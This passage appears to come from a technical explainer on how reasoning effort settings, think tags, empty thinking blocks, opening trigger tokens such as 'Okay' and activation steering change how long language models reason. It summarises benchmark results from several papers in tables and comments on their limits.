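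This gives the model a strong incentive to stop in time, but a badly chosen budget could teach it to guess. Raschka describes a related problem that Moonshot addressed in an earlier model, Kimi K2.5. A model trained with a fixed budget can adapt so closely to short solutions that it no longer benefits from extra tokens. Moonshot therefore alternated between training phases with and without a budget, and applied the budget to a problem only after the model could solve it fairly reliably. In a test on another Kimi model, this method cut token use by 25% to 30% with little change in scores.

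### Merging several specialists into one model

*Kimi K3* (2026) mentions in its abstract reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several effort levels. According to Raschka, in each of three domains Moonshot trained a max-effort specialist with a generous budget, then lowered the budget to produce high-effort and low-effort specialists. It then combined the nine models into one.

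They combined the models by on-policy distillation. During training, the final model writes a reply, and a specialist calculates how probable it would have made each possible next token at every point in that reply. Training then moves the final model's probabilities towards the specialist's. Because the closing think tag is one of those tokens, the final model can learn from a low-effort specialist how likely it should be to stop reasoning at each point. This is much more detailed feedback than a single reward at the end of a reply.

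DeepSeek also used this method. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, then distilled more than ten teachers into one model. DeepSeek has not published the length penalties, but Raschka reports that Think Max had a smaller penalty and a longer context window than Think High.

Distillation can fail if the models are too different. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) found that specialists with very different training did not combine well. Briefly fine-tuning the student model on data like the specialists' own before distillation fixed this.

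### Why the same words have less effect on another model

Raschka argues that DeepSeek's Think Max instruction would not have the same effect if a user pasted it into another model's system message, because it triggers a behaviour that DeepSeek created in training. The instruction itself reads like an ordinary request. It starts with "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and continues with directions to test the logic against edge cases and write out every step, including rejected ideas.

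A line in the prompt affects a model only through what it has learned about such lines. A model that wasn't trained on the Think Max paragraph would read it as ordinary English and would probably write somewhat more, but nobody has calibrated how much more. A model that wasn't trained on "Thinking effort level: 0.3" might barely react to it, because the line means so little in ordinary English.

L1's average length on mathematics stayed close to the requested length for requests from 512 to 3,600 tokens. When Verma raised the limit in prompts to Qwen3-8B, the model's traces grew much less than the limit did. This comparison is rough because Verma set a maximum, used easier problems and tested larger models. Still, the wording was similar, and training was probably the main relevant difference.

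Effort labels don't carry over between models either, even when one model learned from another. NVIDIA created the low-effort mode in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) from examples that gpt-oss-120b wrote at low effort. Nemotron 3 Ultra's medium mode came from gpt-oss-120b's medium setting. But the medium mode in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) came from examples that Kimi K3 wrote at *low* effort.

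The medium mode uses about 2.2 times fewer tokens than the model's regular mode and loses about 9% in accuracy, averaged over a set of benchmarks. Only about 4% of the reinforcement-learning prompts used it, all in mathematics, science and programming, yet it also shortened reasoning on other kinds of task. L1's control became less precise outside its training subject, but L1 had to match a target length, whereas a medium mode only has to reason for less time than the regular one.

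### Effort controls in current products

*Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis work in large companies, ran many current models at every effort level they offered. The table shows average scores for six models. Each row covers only the tasks that the model completed at every level, so scores can't be compared across rows.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
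| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | same as high |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | same as high |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | same as high | 20.5 | 25.4 |

The GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max did slightly worse at high effort than at medium, though differences of one or two points may be noise. Where the table has "same as high", switching between that level and high changes nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, has no effort setting.

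Newer Claude models combine an effort level with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason on each request. *the thinking lever talk*, a third party's notes on a presentation about Claude, describes adaptive thinking as the default after Opus 4.6. In the speaker's demonstration, Opus 4.7 produced a better traffic simulation at each step from low to high to max effort, using up to ten times as many tokens. The presentation recommended extra-high effort for software engineers who don't want to run their own tests.

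### Letting the model choose its effort

With any fixed setting, someone still has to judge how hard the task is. OpenAI tried to automate that judgement with an Auto mode for GPT-5. Raschka calls it "probably more miss than hit" and could no longer find it in the interface in mid-2026. He still expects software to handle more of the choice, with a manual override for users who care most about speed or cost.

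Another approach is to ask the model which effort level to use. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* tests a prompt that shows a model the task and a list of effort levels, and tells it not to start work yet. The prompt also states that longer thinking takes time and money and doesn't help on an easy task. The model must reply with one line naming the lowest level at which it expects to succeed. It has to predict whether it will succeed before trying the problem, which may be difficult when a problem looks easy but contains a trap.

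*HRBench* (2026) puts instructions for choosing an effort level in the task prompt. For gpt-oss, the system message describes low, medium and high effort and tells the model to pick one according to the problem. The prompt for Seed-OSS, an open model from ByteDance, suggests 512 to 1,024 tokens for medium problems and over 4,096 for complex ones. It also tells the model to note in its trace how many tokens it has used and how many remain. This running count could help if models track their own output length poorly.

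A prompt inviting gpt-oss to "use low reasoning effort" only asks for a level, and may work only as an ordinary request. Software that reads the model's choice of level and then changes the actual setting can use the training behind that setting.

### What happens when the prompt and the setting disagree

An effort setting does not cancel other instructions in the prompt. *Think harder*, a test by Raindrop, which sells monitoring tools for AI products, combined several effort levels with two instructions. One told the model to think hard and check its work carefully, and the other told it to keep its reasoning brief. The test used three easy mathematics problems, such as counting the arrangements of the letters in MISSISSIPPI. The table shows average tokens per reply with and without the instruction to think hard in the user's message.

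| Model and effort | Total tokens: without | Total tokens: with | Reasoning tokens: without | Reasoning tokens: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 424 | 704 | 42 | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 212 | 320 | 60 | 114 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 283 | 422 | 144 | 210 |

When told to think harder, Opus 5 used more tokens at low effort than it did at high effort without the instruction (704 against 662). But its reasoning trace grew by only 12 tokens, and almost all the increase was elsewhere. Raindrop suggests that the instruction leads Opus to move some of its reasoning into the visible answer. The Opus result is therefore good evidence about total token use but weak evidence about trace length. Sol's result is more direct evidence about trace length, because its reasoning tokens at low effort nearly doubled, to about the number it used at high effort without the instruction.

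Requests also usually had a stronger effect in the user's message than in the system message. Across 26 combinations of model and effort level, moving "think hard" from the system message to the user's message increased the number of tokens in 23, and moving the request for brevity reduced it in 22. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort used 552 tokens when the brevity request was in the user's message and 805 when it was in the system message.

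Raindrop tested only three easy problems and does not state how many times it ran each combination or whether the instructions changed accuracy. Huang and colleagues' result for gpt-oss-20b still supports the general point, because that model responded strongly to a plain request for brevity despite its training on effort settings.

The easy problems may also exaggerate the effect of wording. Sol's reasoning rose only from 60 tokens at low effort to 144 at max, so a sentence that adds 50 tokens can matter more than a change of effort level. On a problem where the levels differ by thousands of tokens, the same sentence would have to add far more to make up the difference.

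## What do think tags and empty thinking blocks do?

Effort settings act through instructions near the top of the sequence, while think tags act in the model's own reply and control only whether it writes a reasoning trace. If software writes both the opening and closing tags before the model starts, the model usually goes straight to its answer. An empty thinking block removes the trace more reliably than the reasoning, because the model may still work through the problem in its answer.

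### Where the tags come from

The tags come from the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of the two models in *DeepSeek-R1*. The model's two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags, had equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

DeepSeek wanted a clear boundary around the reasoning trace so that people could read and analyse it separately, but otherwise wanted to constrain the model as little as possible.

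Raschka notes that the tags also let chat software find the trace and hide it from the user. He adds that the word "think" has no special role and that any other pair of markers would work.

Training of this kind gives the model a strong tendency to write exploratory text after the opening tag and the answer after the closing tag. A closing tag therefore has much the same effect whether the model or the software wrote it.

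### The switches in hybrid models

Qwen3 has two switches for thinking. The first is a flag, /think or /no_think, which a user adds to a message or a developer adds to the system message. If a conversation has several flags, the model follows the last one. Raschka calls this a soft switch. The model itself has to respond to /no_think by writing an empty pair of tags.

The hard switch is a chat template setting, enable_thinking=False. It makes the template prefill an empty thinking block rather than add a flag to the message. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the block consists of the opening tag, a blank line and the closing tag.

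| Qwen3 setting | Added to the user's message | Already in the reply when the model starts | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | nothing | nothing | both tags with a trace between them, then the answer |
| Soft switch, off | "/no_think" | nothing | an empty pair of tags, then the answer |
| Hard switch, off | nothing | an empty pair of tags | the answer |

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also prefills an empty block when the user turns reasoning off. The GLM-5 models, from the Chinese company Z.ai, use a shorter form. Wen, in *[DON'T MERGE] compare GLM-5.1 and GLM-5 chat_template*, shows it in a side-by-side comparison of their templates. When an earlier reply in the conversation has no trace, or the template has dropped its trace to save space, the template writes a closing tag immediately after the marker that opens the model's turn, with no opening tag. A new reply that starts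 with a lone closing tag, like one that starts with Qwen3's empty block, puts the model at the point where an answer normally begins.

Users can't fully disable thinking on some newer models. Together AI, which hosts open models, says in its documentation that GLM-5.3 is one of them. The closest equivalent is the low-effort setting, which cuts the trace to a few tokens.

### How mixed training examples create the switch

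Qwen built the switch into its largest models by fine-tuning a finished reasoning model on two kinds of example. In one, the user's message contains /think and the reply has a full trace followed by an answer. In the other, the message contains /no_think and the reply has an empty pair of tags before the answer. Qwen left the flag out of some examples with traces to make reasoning the default. In longer conversations, it inserted several flags at random and used replies that matched the last one.

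The examples with traces came from the reasoning model itself, which helped preserve its existing ability. The examples without traces covered many kinds of tasks, including programming, translation, creative writing and role-play. Later reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for responding correctly to the flags, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. The smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes by distillation from the larger ones.

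Qwen kept the empty tags in the second kind of example partly so that developers could use them to turn thinking off. When the template prefills an empty block, the model continues from text that appeared many times in training, always followed by a direct answer.

### Skipping the trace in a model without a switch

The R1-Distill models never had this mixed training. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, made them skip the trace anyway by prefilling a thinking block that contained a single sentence: "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." ("Okay" is also a common first word in real traces.)

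Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and they repeated some tests on the 7B and 14B versions. For comparison, they included a chat-tuned Qwen model with the same architecture and 32 billion parameters. The seven tests were:

- AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which are mathematics competitions
- the mathematics problems in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad questions
- LiveCodeBench
- MiniF2F and ProofNet, which require proofs in a formal language that the program Lean can check

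With no limit on length, skipping the trace cut token use by a factor of 2.0 to 5.1. Accuracy stayed about the same on the two proof tests. On the other five, single attempts were less accurate without a trace, but the gap narrowed when the model had several attempts at each problem.

Ma and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled replies to a problem are correct, then

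$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if 16 of 64 replies are correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 69%. At the largest $k$ in each test (between 16 and 64), replies without a trace matched replies with one. But on AMC and OlympiadBench, the chat-tuned model also caught up, so even the special training for reasoning mattered less there with many attempts.

They then compared the two methods at roughly equal token budgets by limiting replies with a trace to slightly less than the average length of replies without one. If a trace reached the limit, the software closed it and prompted the model for a final answer. On AMC with about 700 tokens, accuracy was 51.3% without a trace and 28.9% with one. At around 3,500 tokens, single attempts were more accurate with a trace. LiveCodeBench was an exception, where the trace helped even at low budgets, probably because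 skipping it saved few tokens on programming problems.

The low-budget result makes sense because a model that skips the trace can finish a short solution in 700 tokens, whereas a model that writes one is often still exploring when the software stops it. The comparison is useful for anyone limited to 700 tokens, but it is weak evidence of how much a trace helps when the model has enough tokens to finish it.

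In the examples that Ma and colleagues give, the user's message also differs between the two conditions. The user asks the model to think carefully and reason step by step in one, and to answer "directly without any thinking process" in the other. Part of the saving may therefore come from the request and not from the prefill. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) uses the same prefill as a baseline but avoids this problem by telling the model to reason step by step in both conditions.

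### Many short answers in parallel

Short replies make it more practical to sample several in parallel and choose the best. The waiting time then depends mainly on the longest reply, but the user still pays for every token.

Choosing among several replies is easy when a program can check each one. For the two proof tests, the table compares one full reply with a reasoning trace to several replies without a trace. Waiting time is the length of the longest reply, in tokens.

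| Test and method | Accuracy | Waiting time | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F, one reply with trace | 34.8% | 7,767 | 743,956 |
| MiniF2F, several replies without | 36.4% | 1,200 | 190,349 |
| ProofNet, one reply with trace | 5.5% | 10,178 | 604,507 |
| ProofNet, several replies without | 6.9% | 1,413 | 145,921 |

Here the short replies were about seven times faster, used a quarter of the tokens and were at least as accurate. This is the strongest evidence in the paper for skipping the trace, although it depends on having a perfect checker.

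Most questions have no such checker. Ma and colleagues instead used token probabilities to calculate the model's confidence in each reply, then held a vote weighted by that confidence. The next table shows accuracy when both methods used this vote under the same token limit.

| Test | Token limit per reply | With trace | Without trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1,800 | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 3,500 | 46.7% | 50.0% |
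| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 4,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 3,000 | 58.5% | 55.8% |

Skipping the trace helped most at the tightest limit. With 3,500 tokens, it led by only one question out of 30 on each AIME, and with 3,000 tokens on OlympiadBench, replies with traces scored higher. Ma and colleagues write, though, that skipping the trace did consistently better on OlympiadBench, and that it beat full-length reasoning there, 55.8% to 54.1%, with a ninth of the waiting time. They compared a vote among many short replies with a single long reply, so the voting may account for much of the gain.

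Voting also doesn't work for LiveCodeBench, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. The only option was to pick the single most confident reply, which was less reliable than voting on the mathematics tests, so the method did poorly on LiveCodeBench.

### Reasoning that moves into the answer

In one example from Ma and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used 6,099 tokens on a problem with two logarithmic equations when it wrote a trace, and 373 when it didn't. Without the trace, the model still reasoned in its reply, where it recalled a rule for logarithms, applied it to the first equation and continued from there.

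The 2025 survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes later experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which reasoning models responded to the prefill in three ways. Sometimes they answered directly, sometimes they resumed thinking and then wrote a second closing tag, and sometimes they resumed thinking but never wrote another tag.

Hybrid models with a trained switch show a milder version of this. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls it leakage and compares Qwen3-8B in both modes with the older, chat-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Length is the average number of tokens per reply.

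| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking on: length | Qwen3-8B, off: length | Qwen2.5-7B: length | Qwen3-8B, on: accuracy | Qwen3-8B, off: accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,384 | 958 | 703 | 92.8% | 82.9% | 59.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 11,395 | 4,062 | 1,729 | 63.3% | 24.0% | 6.7% |
| GPQA | 7,451 | 1,365 | 775 | 59.1% | 47.9% | 30.2% |

Turning thinking off shortened replies by 64% to 82%, but on AIME they still averaged more than 4,000 tokens and contained words typical of reasoning traces, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Across all the MATH-500 replies, Qwen3-8B used these words 83,703 times with thinking on and 646 times with it off, while Qwen2.5-7B never used them.

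By that count, over 99% of the self-correction disappeared. Wang and colleagues used a broader measure of leakage, which counted any visible chain of reasoning, including an ordinary worked solution. They had gpt-oss-20b judge replies from three Qwen3 models with thinking off, and it flagged 92% to 100% of them as having reasoning outside the empty block. In their AIME example, the prompt includes an instruction to "reason step by step". Qwen2.5-7B probably also wrote out its steps, since a bare answer to a MATH-500 problem doesn't take 703 tokens.

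A controlled experiment gives better evidence that training on traces affects replies with thinking off. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples each: one only on replies with traces, one only on replies without them, and one on a mixture. On MATH-500 with thinking off, the mixed model averaged 2,971 tokens and 77.4% accuracy, compared with 430 tokens and 53.1% for the model trained only on replies without traces. The leaked reasoning seems to have helped the model solve problems. On AIME 2024, the difference in length was much smaller (854 tokens against 583).

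### Can better training stop the leakage?

Wang and colleagues found four changes that shortened replies with thinking off: more training data, a larger share of examples without traces, different questions for the two modes, and training on traces alone before mixing the modes. The last resembles the order Qwen used. With 20,000 examples, it reduced the average reply on MATH-500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. Wang and colleagues suspect that learning to reason and learning when to reason interfere with each other if they happen together, but haven't tested this.

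Their final recipe used 140,000 examples and the two-stage order. Compared with their original mixture, it shortened replies on MATH-500 with thinking off from 1,086 tokens to 586 and reduced the count of words like "wait" from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy stayed at about 63%, still below the 75.4% that the chat-tuned model scored in the same comparison before this training.

Another approach is to give each mode some parameters of its own. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) duplicates the feed-forward blocks, the parts of the network that process each token separately. The last flag in the prompt selects one set of blocks for the whole reply. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME 2024, this shortened replies with thinking off from 8,665 tokens to 4,101, compared with the earlier recipe on the same data. Words like "wait" fell from 6.0 per reply to 0.35, and accuracy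 rose from 35.3% to 44.7%.

Even then, 4,101 tokens is a long reply for a mode meant to answer directly. With a Qwen2.5 model on GPQA, the separate blocks eliminated words like "wait" but lengthened replies from 2,910 to 3,857 tokens. A reply with few such words can therefore still be long.

### What kind of question produces reasoning in the answer?

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with thinking turned off, except for Gemini 3 Flash, which they set to its minimum thinking level. GPT-5.5 judged whether the text before each final answer contained at least one step of real inference. Its labels agreed with those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time. The second column below shows the results with these settings and no further instruction, and the third shows the results with the added instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

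| Type of question | Replies with reasoning, thinking off | Replies with reasoning, after the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that switches for turning off thinking are unreliable. This seems too harsh for the second column, because the prompt there asked only for a final answer in a box and did not discourage the model from showing its work. The third column is better evidence that models disobey. The open-ended questions were all mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, and the models reasoned on most of them despite a direct instruction not to.

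A question's subject explains only part of the pattern. Qwen3-32B included reasoning in 87% of its replies to a set of multiple-choice questions. When Lei and colleagues rewrote the same questions, that share fell to 37% for a yes-or-no version and rose to 90% for an open-ended one. Checking a proposed answer apparently requires less written reasoning than producing one.

Suppressing this reasoning with the added instruction lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 percentage points in the five models that can turn thinking off completely. A harsher method prefilled the answer with "The answer is" and the start of a box, so that the model had to commit to an answer before it could write any steps. Across three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek V4 Flash, this reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended questions, but only from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes-or-no questions. Some models tried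 to reason inside the box or corrected themselves afterwards, but only the first boxed answer counted.

A model given an empty thinking block can still write out reasoning steps in its reply. This probably explains why hybrid models remain fairly accurate on easier mathematics with thinking off, and why their replies grow so long on AIME.

### Are the tags cosmetic?

Raschka calls think tags "cosmetic with respect to reasoning ability". He thinks developers could train the same model without them and probably reach similar scores. He cites no experiment that does this, but other results are consistent with his view. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues got models to reason without any tags. Lei and colleagues found that when thinking was off, adding "Think step by step" often brought visible reasoning outside the tags back to near its usual level.

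Yet in Qwen3-8B, an empty pair of tags can lower AIME accuracy from 63% to 24%. The choice of marker is arbitrary before training, and the ability to reason comes from the rewards and examples. But during training, the model learns to write long, self-correcting text after the opening tag and a tidier solution after the closing one, so the marker then determines which of the two it writes.

Further training can break the association. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports on Qwen3 models fine-tuned to assign standard disease codes to tumour diagnoses written in German. The models learned to answer directly and no longer wrote a trace, even with thinking mode on.

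There is little direct evidence about what happens when a user tells a chat-tuned model without such training to put its reasoning in think tags. The closest case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was not chat-tuned but was prompted to use the tags from the first training step. Its accuracy rose steeply during training while the prompt stayed the same, so the tags can't have caused the improvement.

A chat-tuned model would probably treat the tags as a formatting request and put its ordinary step-by-step reasoning between them. Any increase in length could then come from the request to reason rather than the tags. Researchers would have to give one chat-tuned model the same request to reason with and without tags, then compare length and accuracy, to separate the two effects.

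## Can the first words of a trace decide how long it becomes?

In several open reasoning models, changing the first word of a trace can greatly lengthen or shorten it. Traces that begin with "Okay" tend to be long and full of checks, while traces that begin with "To" or "First" tend to be short and direct. These words act as trigger tokens, which affect how long a model reasons regardless of their literal meaning. The best available explanation is that the models learned the association from their training examples.

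### Short and long traces open differently

*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 100 shortest replies to MATH-500, which averaged 263 tokens, with its 100 longest, which averaged 24,389. The short replies consistently started with "To" or "First", and the long ones with "Okay" or "Alright".

Easy problems might produce both a brisk opening and a short trace, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the word matters. Lin and colleagues therefore prefilled "To" straight after the opening think tag on every question, easy or hard, and let the model continue. Averaged over AIME, MATH-500, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, the 7B model used 5.4 times fewer tokens than usual and the 32B model 3.3 times fewer. The word clearly affects length, but it also reduces accuracy. The 7B model kept only 60% of its usual accuracy and the 32B model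 68%.

The two kinds of trace differ from the first sentence onward. In one problem, the task is to find the greatest integer $x$ that makes $|6x^2 - 47x + 15|$ prime. The trace that starts with "To" begins factoring the quadratic immediately and reaches the numbers −45 and −2 within a few lines. In about the same space, the trace that starts with "Okay" restates the question, defines a prime number and suggests factoring as a possible approach.

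Whether the slower style helps depends on the question. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) gave R1-Distill-Llama-8B the sum 66 + 50 in base 7, where the correct answer is 146. Without a prefill, the model started with "First", made a carrying error and answered 116. When they prefilled "Okay", it worked out the sum both through base 10 and directly in base 7, rechecked each step and answered 146. On this kind of arithmetic, openings such as "Okay" raised accuracy by up to 60%.

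The same word led to worse answers on simple factual questions. Asked for the capital of Greece, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered "Athens" at once when its trace started with "The". When the trace started with "Okay", the model went back and forth for several paragraphs and settled on Thessaloniki. Here the extra checking seems to have led the model away from the correct answer.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the models' own choice of opening suited these questions badly. The models mostly reasoned in the short style on the base-7 sums and in the long style on the capitals. On four mathematics tests, the choice of opening changed the average length by a factor of up to 5.8.

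### An ellipsis sometimes makes the model skip its trace

The trigger can also be punctuation. *Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin et al., 2025) placed three dots on a line of their own after the opening tag. Some models then often wrote the closing tag immediately and went on to the answer, but at other times they wrote a full trace.

The table compares this with the usual start and with the prefill from Ma and colleagues, which is a statement that the model has finished thinking. The figures are averages over five mathematics tests.

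| Model | Usual start | Ellipsis | Prefill that skips the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.6%, 10,633 tokens | 44.2%, 7,453 tokens | 37.5%, 2,528 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 56.7%, 5,817 tokens | 55.4%, 5,511 tokens | 44.6%, 2,403 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.4%, 7,815 tokens | 63.6%, 7,564 tokens | 43.4%, 1,496 tokens |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 70.5%, 9,053 tokens | 70.9%, 8,933 tokens | 54.7%, 2,722 tokens |

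The ellipsis cut length by 30% in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and by 5% or less in the other three models, including both 7B models. DeepScaleR is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after further reinforcement learning, so the contrast between the first two rows suggests that more training can make a model less sensitive to such a cue. Tu and colleagues suggest that Skywork's training has left it with a fixed habit of reasoning that an ellipsis doesn't change.

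Tu and colleagues sorted MATH-500 into eight levels of difficulty and found that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B skipped its trace about equally often at every level. Occasional skips would be useful if they happened on the easy problems. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to decide according to the difficulty of the question, the skips remained just as unrelated to difficulty, and average accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.9%.

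Reinforcement learning did produce sensible choices. Tu and colleagues kept the ellipsis in place and gave the model these rewards:

| Reply | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| with a trace | +1 | 0 |
| without a trace | +2 | −1 |

Under these rewards, skipping the trace is better only when the model is likely to be right without it. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$ without a trace and $q$ with one, its expected reward is $3p - 1$ for skipping and $q$ for writing the trace. A model that is 90% accurate either way should skip, for an expected reward of 1.7 instead of 0.9. If skipping would lower its accuracy from 80% to 40%, it should write the trace, for an expected reward of 0.8 instead of 0.2.

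The model drifted towards always writing a trace, so Tu and colleagues at first also reduced the reward for whichever behaviour was too common. A later stage of training favoured shorter correct answers. The trained 1.5B model averaged 51.7% with 5,108 tokens, scoring higher than the original model with fewer tokens. On MATH-500, it was right 90.1% of the time when it skipped the trace and 56.4% when it wrote one, as one would expect if it wrote traces mainly for harder problems. After training, removing the dots made little difference, and the model averaged 52.1% with 5,408 tokens without them.

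### How Mid-Think combines two triggers

An empty thinking block reliably makes a hybrid model such as Qwen3 skip the trace. In *Mid-Think* (January 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues studied which tokens make the model's thinking and non-thinking modes behave differently, then mixed those tokens to get behavior between the two.

They started with attention. Before a language model scores the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the calculation. For Qwen3-8B, Yang and colleagues averaged these weights over everything the model wrote, and compared the weight on one opening token with the weight on the rest of the prompt:

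$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{attention to the trigger token}}{\text{average attention to the other prompt tokens}}$$

"Okay" received 3.18 times the average attention with thinking on, and the line break after the closing tag received 5.27 times the average with thinking off. This makes both tokens candidates but doesn't prove that they control anything, since a token can attract attention without changing the outcome.

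Yang and colleagues tested this directly by starting Qwen3-8B's replies in five different ways and measuring accuracy on MATH-500, the AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and GPQA. They also counted words such as "wait", a rough measure of self-correction.

| Start of the reply | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA | "Wait" count on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty thinking block | 83.2% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 447 |
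| Think tag, then "Okay" (standard thinking) | 94.6% | 71.6% | 60.9% | 40,342 |
| "Okay" without any tag | 94.1% | 72.7% | 59.3% | 40,407 |
| An invented "reason" tag, then "Okay" | 94.0% | 72.7% | 56.6% | 38,067 |
| Empty thinking block, then "Okay" | 92.3% | 55.3% | 47.3% | 19,360 |

Removing the think tag made almost no difference as long as the reply started with "Okay". This fits Raschka's view that the tags are cosmetic, even though this model was trained with them. In the last row, adding one word after the empty block recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost on AIME.

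Yang and colleagues conclude that a few trigger tokens, rather than the instruction to think or not to think, control the two modes. The table only partly supports this because it has no row in which a think tag is followed by a word other than "Okay". The tag might also have started a long trace without "Okay".

The Mid-Think format builds on that last row. The software prefills four things:

1. an empty thinking block
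2. a blank line
3. an opening tag with an unfamiliar name, such as "reason", "begin" or "less think"
4. the word "Okay"

The model continues from "Okay", writes a shorter trace than usual, closes the new tag and answers. It now attends to both triggers, with an attention ratio of 2.10 for "Okay" and 3.08 for the line break after the empty block.

The next table compares Mid-Think with other methods on MATH-500, using Qwen3-14B. Lengths cover the whole reply, so the average is above 2,000 tokens even when reasoning is limited to 2,000.

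| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 86.3% | 899 |
| Limit of 2,000 reasoning tokens | 89.6% | 2,673 |
| Prompt asking for brevity | 91.2% | 3,131 |
| Mid-Think, "reason" tag | 92.1% | 2,589 |
| Mid-Think, "less think" tag | 93.3% | 2,655 |
| Limit of 5,000 reasoning tokens | 92.2% | 4,136 |
| Full trace | 94.4% | 4,904 |

With the "reason" tag, Mid-Think used 17% fewer tokens than the brevity prompt, a moderate reduction. Its accuracy was 0.9 points higher, but that is only four or five of the 500 problems, so the two are best treated as about equally accurate. The comparison used only one wording of the brevity prompt, and other wordings might have done better or worse.

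Yang and colleagues also measured how accurate the model would be if it answered from only the first part of a full trace. Mid-Think has no advantage over this on MATH-500, where the first 40% of the trace gave 92.2% accuracy with 2,473 tokens. Cutting traces short isn't a practical alternative, though, since the model has to write the whole trace before anyone can keep 40% of it. Mid-Think did have a clear advantage on GPQA, scoring 53.9% with 1,763 tokens, while the first tenth of a full trace gave 41.5% at almost exactly the same length. A complete trace still did much better, with 63.1% at 7,799 tokens.

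### One midpoint or a dial?

The "mid" in the name is approximate. How far the format moves a model from one mode towards the other varies a lot.

| Model and test | No trace | Mid-Think | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, MATH-500 | 75.6%, 1,047 tokens | 89.4%, 3,333 tokens | 90.6%, 4,031 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 60.8%, 1,045 tokens | 72.6%, 2,062 tokens | 85.6%, 4,345 tokens |
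| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 68.2%, 718 tokens | 74.6%, 1,655 tokens | 86.8%, 3,957 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 40.8%, 760 tokens | 49.7%, 2,212 tokens | 65.9%, 9,931 tokens |
| Qwen3-14B, LiveCodeBench | 46.8%, 509 tokens | 62.7%, 2,147 tokens | 72.3%, 8,959 tokens |

Phi-4-mini-reasoning recovered over 90% of the accuracy it lost by skipping the trace, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B recovered only about a third. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that users can't set Mid-Think to produce a trace of a chosen length, such as 10% or 70% of the usual.

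Lin and colleagues used the same contrast between short and long openings to control length more finely. They collected pairs of traces for the same problem, one starting with "To" and one in the model's normal style, and recorded the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while predicting the next token) near the start of each. They found the main direction in which the two sets of activations differ. Adding a multiple of that direction as the model writes each token pushes it towards the short style, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

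| Strength of the push | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| +16 (towards short) | 74.3%, 721 tokens | 21.7%, 1,784 tokens |
| +8 | 87.6%, 1,496 tokens | 56.7%, 5,950 tokens |
| +4 | 92.0%, 2,089 tokens | 60.8%, 8,000 tokens |
| 0 | 94.2%, 2,947 tokens | 69.2%, 10,680 tokens |
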